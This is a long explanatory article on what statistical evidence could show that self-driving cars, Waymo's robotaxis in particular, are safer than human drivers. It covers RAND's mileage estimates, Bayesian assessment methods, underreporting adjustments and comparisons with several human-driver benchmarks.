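# What statistical evidence can show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers

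## How many miles would prove it: the RAND calculation

Software steers, brakes and accelerates a self-driving car, using cameras and other sensors to work out what is on the road. Some of these cars carry a person who must be ready to take over, while others have nobody at the wheel. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs a driverless taxi service in the United States. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities after Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened that September. The fleet had passed 3,000 cars by December 2025, according to Oh of Sherwood News, and by the spring of 2026 was providing half a million paid rides a week.

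Waymo publishes its safety record in rider-only miles, which are miles its cars drive with no human driver inside. Despite the name, the total includes miles the car drives empty on its way to pick someone up. Hubbard (2026) found in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo now drives nearly half its California miles without a passenger. An empty car can still hit someone, but it has no occupants who could be injured.

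A growing fleet can have more crashes each year even if its driving improves, so researchers divide crashes by miles driven. The inverse, miles per crash, is easy to misread because equal increases don't mean equal reductions in crashes. In an example from Waymo's safety data page, going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash cuts the crash rate by half, while going from 750,000 to 1 million cuts it by a quarter. The human crash rate used for comparison is called the human benchmark.

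Crashes also need sorting by severity. Most only damage property. In more serious crashes, someone reports an injury, and Waymo separately counts crashes that set off an airbag. A crash counts as serious-injury-or-worse if police record at least one person as seriously injured or killed. Deaths are the outcome people care about most, but they are also by far the rarest, and their rarity causes nearly all the statistical difficulty.

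### Counting rare events

If crashes of some kind happen at a steady average rate, and one crash doesn't change the chance of another, the number of crashes in a given distance follows a Poisson distribution. If the average for that distance is m, the chance of exactly k crashes is e^(−m) × m^k / k!, so the chance of no crashes is e^(−m). That chance is 37% when the average is one crash and 5% when the average is three.

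Neither assumption holds exactly in real driving. New software changes the rate, and deaths come in clusters because a single crash can kill several people. The model is still a reasonable starting point, and it shows how little information a small count gives about the rate.

Statisticians express that uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range computed so that, over many repetitions, 95% of such ranges would contain the true rate. Waymo's page gives the example of a school district where 30% of pupils fail an exam, so a class of 20 should have about six failures. If one class has ten, the Poisson interval runs from roughly 5 to 18, which includes six, so the class may just have been unlucky. If another class has only one, the interval ends at about 5.6, below the expected six, and the teacher can reasonably claim to have done better than the district. A class of 20 is enough to detect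 a difference that large, but detecting a modest one would take many more observations.

### A record without a death

In April 2016, Nidhi Kalra, an information scientist, and Susan Paddock, a statistician, applied this reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety*. Both worked at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation. Kalra disclosed that her spouse was then a principal engineer on Google's driverless car project, and stated that neither the spouse nor Google had influenced the work. Google's fleet of 55 cars, the forerunner of Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and had been in 11 crashes, none of them fatal. Human drivers would have caused about 0.014 deaths on average over that distance, so the absence of deaths was almost no evidence of how safe the cars were.

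Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 rates for American roads as their benchmark, which were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. They began with the easiest case, asking how far a fleet would have to drive without a single death before its record was evidence that it was safer than human drivers.

If the fleet were exactly as deadly as human drivers, its chance of covering n miles without a death would be e^(−rate × n). Set that chance to 5% and solve:

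miles = −ln(0.05) / rate = 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million

Kalra and Paddock wrote the formula in terms of reliability, the chance of driving one mile without a failure, but at rates this low the two versions agree. The same calculation gives 3.9 million miles without an injury or 1.6 million without a reported crash.

The 95% confidence level means that a fleet no safer than people would produce such a clean record at most one time in twenty, not that the fleet has a 95% probability of being safer. Choosing 99% confidence instead would raise the requirement to about 420 million miles, and choosing 50%, which Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes accept for components, would lower it to about 64 million. Their bound is also one-sided. The upper end of an ordinary two-sided 95% interval, the kind Waymo publishes, would not drop to the human rate until about 340 million miles.

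A fleet that is safer than human drivers could easily fail this test. With half their death rate, it would still be expected to have about 1.5 deaths over 275 million miles, and its chance of passing by having none is 22%. A test with such a small chance of detecting a real improvement has low statistical power. Even a fleet that is 80% safer would fail almost half the time.

A fleet can still pass the test after a death, but it needs more miles. Kalra and Paddock gave the general formula in a footnote, which adds up the chances of seeing zero, one, two and so on up to k failures. With one death, the fleet needs about 435 million miles to support the same claim, and with two, about 580 million. Human drivers would average 4.7 deaths over the first distance and 6.3 over the second, so a fleet that only just passes has had far fewer deaths than human drivers would average. The gap has to be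 this large because, with so few deaths, a slightly better record could easily be luck.

### Measuring the rate, and beating the human one

Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles it would take to estimate a fleet's rate to within 20%. The relative uncertainty of a count is inversely proportional to the square root of the count, so this takes (1.96 / 0.2)², or 96, events. If the fleet's death rate is the same as that of human drivers, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles.

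The 8.8 billion miles is the distance needed to estimate a fleet's death rate precisely, though people sometimes misread it as the distance needed to show that self-driving cars are safe. The figure rises as cars get safer, because a fleet with half the death rate must drive twice as far to accumulate 96 deaths. By contrast, the safer a fleet is, the fewer miles it takes to show that it is safer than human drivers.

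To compare the fleet with human drivers, the RAND researchers assumed that its true death rate was 20% below the human one. About 5 billion miles would then give an even chance of a statistically significant result. An 80% chance, a common target for statistical power, would take a little over 11 billion miles. The table gives their results and the time a fleet of 100 cars would need to cover each distance, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

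| What the miles should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, given a record with no such event | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Fleet's rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
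| Rate lower than the human one, if it is truly 20% lower (80% power) | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The journal version, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to safety* (2016), has the same nine mileages and adds two warnings. Test miles must match the mix of conditions in which people drive, so if 10% of human miles are in snow, 10% of the test miles should be too. Developers will also keep improving the cars during a test that lasts years, and because the technology will have changed by the end, the test may need still more miles.

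The "billions of miles" depend heavily on the 20%. Write A for the fleet's improvement over humans and H for the human rate, and the RAND formula comes down to

miles = 6.2 × (1 − A) / (A² × H)

Kalra and Paddock reported that demonstrating a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles, 19 times as many as a 20% improvement, mostly because of the A² term. They chose 20% as an illustration, not as a forecast based on data, and plotted other margins too.

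Kalra and Paddock's formula, however, becomes unreliable at large margins. For a fleet that is 80% safer, it gives about 177 million miles, which is fewer than the 275 million needed with no deaths. The error arises because they approximated the Poisson distribution with the normal (Gaussian) distribution, which they said suits counts above about 30. Over the distance the formula gives, a fleet that is 20% safer would have about 99 deaths, so the approximation causes little error, but a fleet that is 80% safer would have fewer than one. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), an engineering paper, raised this objection to RAND's estimates and to similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, and proposed confidence limits for records of zero to ten fatal crashes.

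The objection is sound, but proof would still take a great many miles. If we use the Poisson distribution directly and keep 80% power, a fleet that is 50% safer needs about 1.8 billion miles and one that is 80% safer needs about 580 million. The mileage needed for deaths therefore falls from billions to hundreds of millions if the cars really are 80% safer.

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a lower injury rate can be shown in fewer miles. The same calculation gives about 25 million miles for a fleet with half the human rate of reported injuries and 8 million for one with a fifth of that rate. Waymo had driven 271 million rider-only miles by the end of June 2026, far more than either figure. Fortune (2016) printed Paddock's remark that even 10 million miles would not allow statistical conclusions about safety. She was right about deaths, but the claim was too sweeping, since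 a fleet with an 80% lower rate of reported crashes would need only about 3.3 million miles.

These calculations treat the human rate as known. Kalra and Paddock listed reasons to doubt it: a single year is only a sample, many crashes and injuries are never recorded, and human driving keeps changing (the American death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994). They recommended a test that treats both rates as uncertain, which would take more miles. That test addresses the sampling problem, which is minor anyway. In a worked example on Waymo's page, the confidence interval hardly changes once the human data cover more than 100 million miles. Missing reports are a harder problem because they make the human benchmark too low, and more self-driving miles won't correct that.

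### What RAND ruled out

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". They were arguing against a plan to test the cars on public roads until the record proved them safe, and only then sell them. With 100 cars, a larger fleet than any they knew of, proving the cars safe by their death rate would take about 12.5 years if nobody died. Measuring that rate to within 20%, or showing that it was 20% lower than human drivers', would take centuries. They recommended simulation, tests of particular traffic scenarios, pilot studies, and regulations that change as evidence comes in. Even then, they expected some uncertainty to remain when the cars went on sale.

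*Driving to Safety* sometimes goes further, and one passage suggests that driving could not settle at all whether the cars are safer than human drivers. The paper's arithmetic doesn't support that for a large fleet already in service, and its proposal for pilot studies assumes that we could learn something from such a fleet.

In December 2025, the software engineer Derek Jones criticized the 100-car assumption on a mailing list for safety engineers. He called the 400-year figure "just silly", since 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini, of City St George's, University of London, replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) that the small fleet fits RAND's question, which was how to justify letting a vehicle into mass use. Whether a vehicle already in mass use has proved safe enough is a separate question.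 He compared this with aviation, where regulators can see in retrospect that most large airliners have had few accidents. When they certify a new type, they have to judge whether it will also have few accidents or will be the rare design that kills many passengers before anyone fixes it.

Strigini's argument is stronger, though Jones's point about scale matters today. FutureSearch, a forecasting site, estimates that Waymo was driving about 6 million miles a week in late November 2026, so the company now covers in under four weeks what RAND's hypothetical fleet would cover in a year. Even at that pace, driving 11 billion miles would take about 36 years.

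### How much do the miles add?

Strigini also objected that the RAND approach treats the car as a black box, about which the assessor knows only how far it has gone without an accident. No company knows so little about a car when it puts it on the road. In 1993, he and Bev Littlewood had argued that assessors should ask how much a period of safe operation should add to the confidence they had beforehand. They found that in civil aviation, the limited flying before certification added almost nothing to confidence in a claim of one accident per billion hours.

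Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues (2020) applied this to cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Their method is Bayesian, meaning it starts from a degree of belief, called a prior, and updates it as evidence arrives. Such methods usually require the assessor to supply a complete prior, with a probability for every possible death rate, and nobody has good grounds for one. Zhao and colleagues require only a partial statement of belief, such as "I am 90% confident that this car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers." They then find, among all the priors that fit the statement, the one least favourable to the car.

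When no deaths have occurred, the worst case puts the 90% on a car exactly 100 times safer than human drivers and the other 10% on a car only very slightly worse than them, because that car is the hardest to rule out. The odds between the two start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. That is an improvement by a factor of 2.1, which takes 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who begins with only 10% confidence starts at 1 to 9 and needs a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. An assessor who starts at even odds would need about 273 million, almost exactly RAND's figure.

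Human drivers would cover 69 million miles without a death nearly half the time. A test of that length without a death raises the assessor's confidence only from 90% to 95%, so the argument depends on how the assessor justifies the initial 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on a simple backup system, separate from the machine-learning software, that engineers can verify by conventional methods and that brings the car to a safe stop. They concede that how to justify such strong beliefs still needs research.

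A death during testing sharply raises the required mileage. Under RAND's approach, it rises from 275 million miles to 435 million. Under the formula from Zhao and colleagues, it rises from 69 million to roughly 1.6 billion for the assessor who began at 90%. This is because the least favourable prior now assumes that the good car causes only one death per 10^15 miles, and such a car would almost never have killed anyone. Much of the increase comes from that figure, which Zhao and colleagues chose as the limit of what present vehicles could achieve. Setting the limit at one death per 10^12 miles lowers the requirement to about 920 million. It still seems right to me that an assessor whose strong prior beliefs reduced the initial requirement should face a larger increase when the evidence goes against those beliefs, though perhaps not one this large.

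The same team asked what happens when the company changes the software or moves to a new city. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse can count those miles toward it. One who is 99% sure needs about 19 million more miles from the new version, and one who is 80% sure needs about 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed. That requirement is higher because the assessor started with a strong belief about the old version's design, but assumes only that the new one is probably no worse.

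Later work has tried to use miles as they accumulate. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", a scheme by Bishop and colleagues in which a company releases its cars in stages. At each stage, the assessor makes a claim only about the next limited stretch of driving. Few cars are on the road while confidence is low, and each safe stretch supports a stronger prediction for the next.

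## Waymo's crash record against police data on human drivers

Waymo has driven enough miles for researchers to compare its injury rate with a human benchmark, so the remaining doubts are mostly about the data. Waymo's reports of its own crashes and police records of human drivers' crashes differ in what they include, and the comparison depends on how researchers reconcile them.

### How Waymo builds the comparison

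Waymo takes data on its own crashes from reports filed under the Standing General Order, which has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) since 2021. At first, companies had to report any physical contact. An amendment that took effect on June 16, 2025 added a property damage threshold closer to those in police reporting rules. Waymo says the change should barely affect its published results because companies must still report every crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag.

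Waymo counts these crashes regardless of fault. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records also leave out untouched vehicles. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes an SUV driver who, by Waymo's account, hit the far curb after swerving away from a Waymo that was preparing to change lanes. Waymo's method would not count that crash even if its car had caused it. The same rule applies to human drivers, so it is fair unless robotaxis startle other drivers more often than human drivers do.

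To identify serious-injury-or-worse crashes, Waymo requests the police reports. If it can't get a report before publication, it marks the crash as unknown.

The human benchmark comes from state crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers limit the data to passenger vehicles and exclude freeways, where Waymo's cars have driven few miles. Scanlon and colleagues published these benchmarks in 2024. Kusano and colleagues extended them in a peer-reviewed 2025 study of Waymo's first 56.7 million rider-only miles, and the company's data page still uses their method.

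Crashes are more common in dense parts of a city, where Waymo does much of its driving, so the researchers also reweight the human benchmark to match where Waymo drives. For example, if human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two elsewhere, and do a tenth of their driving downtown, their average is 2.4. If Waymo does half its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 4. Waymo makes this adjustment by dividing the map into small cells, but it can't do the same for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

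Finally, Waymo counts crashed vehicles per mile for both its robotaxis and human drivers. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A collision between a robotaxi and a human-driven car adds one vehicle to Waymo's count, so 3.3 is the right comparison. Using 1.9 would understate the human rate by over 40%.

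Waymo (2026) announced its latest results on September 24, 2026, covering 271.3 million rider-only miles through June. The approximate counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it publishes.

| Crash outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |

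The exact 95% Poisson interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8. Dividing both ends by the 58 expected crashes gives 1% and 15%, so if the benchmark is exact, the reduction is between about 85% and 99%. The benchmark would have to be more than six times too high for the interval to include no difference. The exact size of the reduction is less certain, because a few missing police reports could change it. With six serious crashes instead of three, the reduction would be 90%. Waymo doesn't yet publish a separate comparison for deaths.

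### Crashes that never reach the police

The standard estimates of underreporting come from a 2023 NHTSA report by Blincoe and colleagues on the costs of American crashes. Using police records, insurance data and a national phone survey, they estimated that 31.9% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Waymo's page gives their estimate for crashes that only damage property as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another. This discrepancy doesn't affect the results above, which exclude such crashes unless an airbag deployed.

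Waymo has to report nearly every crash, so comparing its reports with raw police counts would favour human drivers. The company therefore assumes that the police record only 68% of human injury crashes and raises that benchmark by about 47%. It doesn't adjust the benchmarks for the other two outcomes. No estimate of underreporting exists for airbag crashes. People are less likely to leave a serious crash unreported, but some probably do. As far as underreporting is concerned, those two human benchmarks are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

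Without the adjustment, the injury benchmark falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 crashed vehicles per million miles, and Waymo's reduction falls from 82% to about 74%. The effect is larger where Waymo's advantage is smaller. The reduction falls from 65% to about 49% in Los Angeles, but only from 90% to 85% in San Francisco.

A national estimate is also least reliable for those city results. Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may vary by place and that it has no straightforward way to put a confidence interval on the 32%. Its published error bars exclude this uncertainty. The airbag result is a useful check because it needs no adjustment and doesn't depend on anyone claiming an injury. It shows the same 82% reduction.

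### The IIHS study

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, accounted for underreporting by limiting the robotaxi companies' reports to crashes that people would report. They noted that the alternative, adding unreported crashes to the human count, assumes that those crashes resemble the minor ones the companies report. Their study was for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit that car insurers fund.

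The analysis started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates, leaving 977 incidents. About a quarter of those happened off public roads or with the automation switched off, or weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate arm coming down on a car. That left 736 crashes with usable narratives.

The three authors then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. They considered a report unlikely when someone complained of pain but left the scene, and they always counted crashes in which an airbag deployed. At least two of the three had to agree, and they discussed the cases where no two did. They counted "maybe" as "yes", which raises the robotaxis' crash count.

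This left 159 crashes across all companies, 64 of which involved driverless Waymos, which had driven about 50 million miles. For human drivers, the researchers used police-reported crashes and federal mileage estimates for the same urban areas, again excluding freeways.

| City | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
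| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall reduction is 60% to 75%. For injury crashes, the reduction was 81% (68% to 89%). The combined human rate gives most weight to the places where people drive most, but weighting the cities by Waymo's mileage instead produces almost the same overall reduction, 67%.

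The Austin result means very little because it is based on only two crashes, which is consistent with anything from 87% fewer crashes than human drivers to nearly four times as many. San Francisco's 25 crashes are more informative, though a Poisson interval still runs from about 4% to 58% fewer.

The San Francisco result also depends on which streets the benchmark covers. During the study period, Waymo drove mostly within San Francisco, but the human data cover an urban area that includes Oakland and other surrounding places. Human drivers in that area had about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71, or about 4.6 before the adjustment for underreporting. The choice of area and its weighting therefore seem to matter much more than underreporting. Waymo's benchmark better matches the streets its cars drove on, so I think the 35% figure understates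 the improvement, but Waymo's 90% figure depends heavily on how accurate that match is.

Elsewhere, the two sets of results differ partly because they measure different things. The 68% includes crashes that only damaged property, while Waymo's 82% covers injury crashes. For injury crashes, the percentages are nearly the same, but the underlying rates differ. Teoh and colleagues put Waymo at 0.28 injury crashes per million miles and human drivers at 1.49, while Waymo's page lists 0.67 and 3.77. Teoh and colleagues excluded some minor injuries from Waymo's count and didn't add unreported crashes to the human count. Even if Waymo's higher rate is compared with the lower human rate, which is unfair to Waymo, its cars have 55% fewer injury crashes per mile.

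### How much depends on judgment

Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report is subjective, and that the narratives often lack detail. They excluded 308 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes as too minor. Counting all 372 would put Waymo's rate at 7.4 crashes per million miles, above the human rate of 4.06.

But Waymo's advantage would disappear only if they had wrongly rejected about 139 of the 308 crashes, or 45%. Their own check suggests a much smaller error. Across all the companies, the federal data mentioned police involvement in 16% of the crashes they rejected and 68% of those they confidently accepted.

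Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that some reportable crashes may be missed because the companies' narratives omit relevant details. Jang had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, apply a similar test to the narratives, then compared its answers with other fields in the same federal records. The model rejected 7.5% of crashes with a recorded injury because the narrative didn't mention one, and 46% of crashes in which the record named a police agency. The IIHS count may therefore be somewhat low, although it was based on the other fields as well as the narratives.

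Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury rate. The Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study. Six of those 31 crashes caused a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 in which the Waymo car was occupied. If the crashes with empty cars had injured people as often as the others, the 81% reduction in injury crashes would shrink to about 74%. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, so the airbag comparison avoids this problem.

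### Which crashes become rarer

Jang mainly asked whether robotaxis have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. Answering this doesn't require data on miles driven, so he could include every company that files federal reports. He compared 576 driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, 79% of them Waymo's, with a national sample of police-reported crashes.

Two differences between Waymo's crashes and human drivers' crashes held under every definition of a reportable crash used in the analysis. The share of Waymo's crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 23% to 46% of the human share. For single-vehicle crashes, it was 19% to 56% of the human share. The finding on turns is less certain because the federal records can't be used to check directly how accurately the model identified those crashes.

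A type of crash can make up a smaller share of the total just because other crashes increased, but here the rates per mile are also lower. Teoh and colleagues found 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes per mile, and Waymo reports 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers over the same mileage.

Rear-end crashes have fallen less. Jang found that in the more serious ones, robotaxis hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers, the two are equally common. If robotaxis cause people to run into them by braking abruptly, that ratio would make them look safer than they are. Teoh and colleagues found no sign that this was happening on a large scale. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymos 40% less often per mile than human-driven vehicles, though the confidence interval just includes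 no difference.

The results for cyclists show that 50 million miles is too short a distance to estimate the rates of less common crashes precisely. The IIHS study found three cyclist crashes, a rate 19% above that of human drivers, with an interval from 62% below the human rate to almost four times that rate. Waymo's page, which covers over five times the distance, reports nine cyclist injury crashes, compared with 65 expected for human drivers.

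### Who controls the data

The IIHS analysis is independent, but Waymo supplied the mileage and wrote the narratives of its own crashes. Two of the IIHS authors had also worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for studies of this kind.

Henry Liu, director of the University of Michigan's Mcity transport research centre, raised the problem months before the study came out. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) quotes him as saying that he had seen no "unbiased, transparent analysis" and that "we don't have the raw data". Waymo replied that it publishes its crash and location data.

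Those files contain Waymo's mileage by city, the federal report number and outcome of each of its crashes, and human drivers' crashes and mileage by map cell. Anyone can use them to recalculate the rates, classify a crash differently or change the weighting. Outsiders can't watch the sensor recordings or read the redacted parts of the crash narratives, and they don't have Waymo's mileage broken down by lighting or road surface.

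The missing material matters most for judging fault. Understanding AI reviewed 38 Waymo crashes from July 2024 to February 2025 that involved an airbag or an alleged injury, and judged only one to be clearly Waymo's fault. But in most cases it had only Waymo's account. The crash rates avoid this problem because they include crashes regardless of who caused them.

These comparisons still depend on Waymo reporting its crashes and miles honestly. Another robotaxi company, General Motors' Cruise, entered a consent order with NHTSA after it failed to fully report a 2023 crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. Serious crashes are hard to conceal, however, because they also involve police, victims and other drivers. Mileage is harder for outsiders to check, but Waymo's advantage in injury crashes would disappear only if it had overstated its miles almost fourfold, even without the adjustment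 for underreporting. I find that much less plausible than an error in the benchmark.

Liu's objection is therefore a better argument for improving public data than for dismissing the results. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require mileage by month and location, separately for driverless and supervised driving. They also recommend one clearly marked main record per crash, the injury scale that police use, and a field showing whether the software, a person in the car or a remote operator was driving just before impact. They warn that reading every crash narrative will become unmanageable as fleets grow. Waymo told Axios, for *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*, that it supports stronger reporting requirements. For now, the federal data can't show how often other companies' cars crash per mile. The IIHS researchers found 10 reportable crashes involving Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, but couldn't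 calculate a crash rate because they had no mileage data.

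## Which human drivers are the right comparison

The comparisons so far are between Waymo's cars and everyone who drives in the same area, including people who are drunk, texting or exhausted. A robotaxi could crash less often than the average driver in this group and still crash more often than a careful driver or a good taxi driver, so critics have asked for comparisons with safer human drivers.

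### What each benchmark would show

Comparing Waymo with all local drivers shows how crashes would change if its cars replaced average driving. Waymo calls this the effect on the status quo, and says researchers ask the same question about new equipment such as automatic emergency braking. Comparing Waymo with drivers of newer cars helps separate the effect of the software from that of the car's equipment, because newer cars usually have better safety features. Ride-hail and taxi drivers are a relevant comparison because a robotaxi would take over their work. A sober, attentive driver is more of an ideal, a standard that a robotaxi ought to be able to meet. Waymo compares its software with such a driver in studies of collision avoidance, but says that a crash rate for these drivers is difficult to calculate.

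Researchers can't calculate a reliable crash rate for sober drivers in each city because nobody has good local figures for how many miles people drive sober. Waymo says there is also no public source that covers both the mileage and the crashes of taxi or ride-hail drivers across a wide range of crash outcomes.

Even without those figures, we can check whether sober, attentive drivers are likely to be as safe as Waymo, whose injury-crash rate is 82% below the human average. If these drivers had the same rate as Waymo and drove 90% of all miles, they would account for only about 16% of the vehicles in injury crashes. That seems very unlikely, because careless drivers hit careful ones and the crashed-vehicle rate counts both cars. Waymo's rate is therefore probably lower than that of careful drivers, but by less than 82%, and we can't say how much less without the mileage.

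### Insurance claims and newer cars

Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, used insurance claims to compare Waymo with drivers of newer cars. Waymo staff co-wrote the study, which covered 25.3 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Over that distance, the cars had nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims, according to Jang (2026) in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*.

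| Human benchmark | Fewer property damage claims | Fewer bodily injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All insured drivers | 88% | 92% |
| Cars from model years 2018 to 2021 | 86% | 90% |

The choice of benchmark makes little difference here because human drivers of newer cars had only about a fifth fewer injury claims than human drivers in general. The self-driving cars had two claims, which is a small number, but human drivers of newer cars would have had about 20. The Poisson interval for a count of two runs from 0.2 to 7.2, which puts the reduction between 64% and 99%.

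The study used third-party liability claims, in which people seek compensation from whoever harmed them, so its results are closer to a measure of fault than crash counts are. If someone hits a Waymo waiting at a red light, the collision adds to Waymo's crash count but shouldn't lead to a paid claim against Waymo. Claims also don't depend on anyone calling the police. Tilia Gode, Waymo's head of risk and insurance, told NBC Bay Area that claims are still "not a perfect metric", because insurers sometimes pay for reasons other than responsibility.

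The human claim rate is less certain than Waymo's. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, criticized an earlier Swiss Re study of 3.8 million miles because it relied on estimates of how far the insured people drove. The study also combined San Francisco with Phoenix, where driving conditions are very different. If the larger study had the same problem with mileage, Swiss Re's estimates would still have to be a tenth of the true distance to produce a 90% reduction where none existed.

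### Ride-hail drivers in San Francisco

Chen and Shladover, both at the University of California, Berkeley, also compared driverless cars directly with Uber drivers. They could because Uber had given California's ride-hail regulator almost complete data for 2020. Lyft's data for that year were only 30% complete, and both companies heavily redacted their 2021 data. The table shows the results for San Francisco, excluding freeways, with Cruise's two permits combined.

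| Fleet | Period | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber drivers | 2020 | 139 million | 2,158 | 15.5 |
| Self-driving cars with a safety driver | December 2019 to November 2022 | 9.2 million | 145 | 15.7 |
| Driverless Waymos | September 2022 to August 2023 | 1.0 million | 14 | 14.1 |
| Driverless Cruises | March 2022 to August 2023 | 0.7 million | 44 | 60.5 |

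Waymo's rate was 9% below Uber's, but 14 crashes are consistent with a rate anywhere from half to one and a half times Uber's. Chen and Shladover concluded that the samples were too small to show whether automated cars were safer than human drivers.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between Cruise's crash rate and Uber's, because even the lower end of Cruise's interval, 44 crashes per million miles, is nearly three times Uber's rate. Missing mileage may explain part of the gap, since the state's figures include only 0.7 million miles and Cruise had separately reported results for its first million driverless miles. Still, Cruise and Waymo had to report crashes under the same federal rules, so a result for one company's cars can't simply be applied to another's.

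The Uber crash rate could be wrong in either direction. Drivers may not have told Uber about minor crashes, while robotaxi companies had to report all of theirs, so Uber's rate may be too low for a fair comparison. But Chen and Shladover counted all Uber crashes in the city and only the miles of trips that both began and ended there, which raises the rate. Driverless cars also did more of their driving at night, when there was less traffic to collide with. Being safer than Uber drivers is not necessarily a high standard either. Chen and Shladover note that ride-hail drivers are younger and more often male than drivers in general and work longer hours, all of which raise their risk.

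A second ride-hail benchmark differs greatly from the first. The University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI) and a Virginia Tech institute studied leased ride-hail cars in the part of San Francisco where Cruise planned to operate. According to UMTRI's *groundbreaking new approach to generating human driver benchmarks* (2023), national data cover only crashes that police record, so they can't provide a rate for ride-hail driving on slow, crowded streets. The Michigan team found 36 crashes per million miles and the Virginia team found 50. The combined estimate was 64.9, higher than either. Chen and Shladover suspect that the combined estimate counts some crashes twice.

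Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), all of Waymo, compared a longer stretch of the company's driving with that estimate in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*. By the end of October 2023, Waymo's driverless cars had been in 34 crashes over 1.76 million miles in San Francisco, or 19.4 per million. That rate is 70% below the UMTRI estimate but 25% above Chen and Shladover's Uber rate.

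So the same driving record can look much better or somewhat worse than ride-hail drivers' records, depending on the benchmark. Much of the difference probably comes from what counts as a crash. The UMTRI benchmark can include a curb strike that causes no damage, while the Uber figures come from reported incidents. Kusano and colleagues acknowledged that their comparisons for minor crashes were inconclusive, and they put more weight on crashes that police recorded or that injured someone.

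### Cummings's comparison

Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University and former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, reached a much less favourable conclusion in her 2024 paper, *Assessing readiness of self-driving vehicles*. She used crashes that companies had reported in California in 2021 and 2022 under the Standing General Order. According to Kusano and colleagues, she combined driverless and supervised cars, compared them with a national rate of police-reported crashes, and found that Waymo's rate was four times as high.

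Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025) describes a later Cummings study of crashes from December 2021 to November 2023. Average drivers had 2.2 non-fatal crashes per million miles on roads other than interstates. Waymo had about 10, ride-hail drivers nearly 14, and Cruise and Zoox as many as 30 and 40. Cummings told Land Line that Waymo's cars were "at best" on par with ride-hail drivers. She called those drivers about four to six times more dangerous than the average driver.

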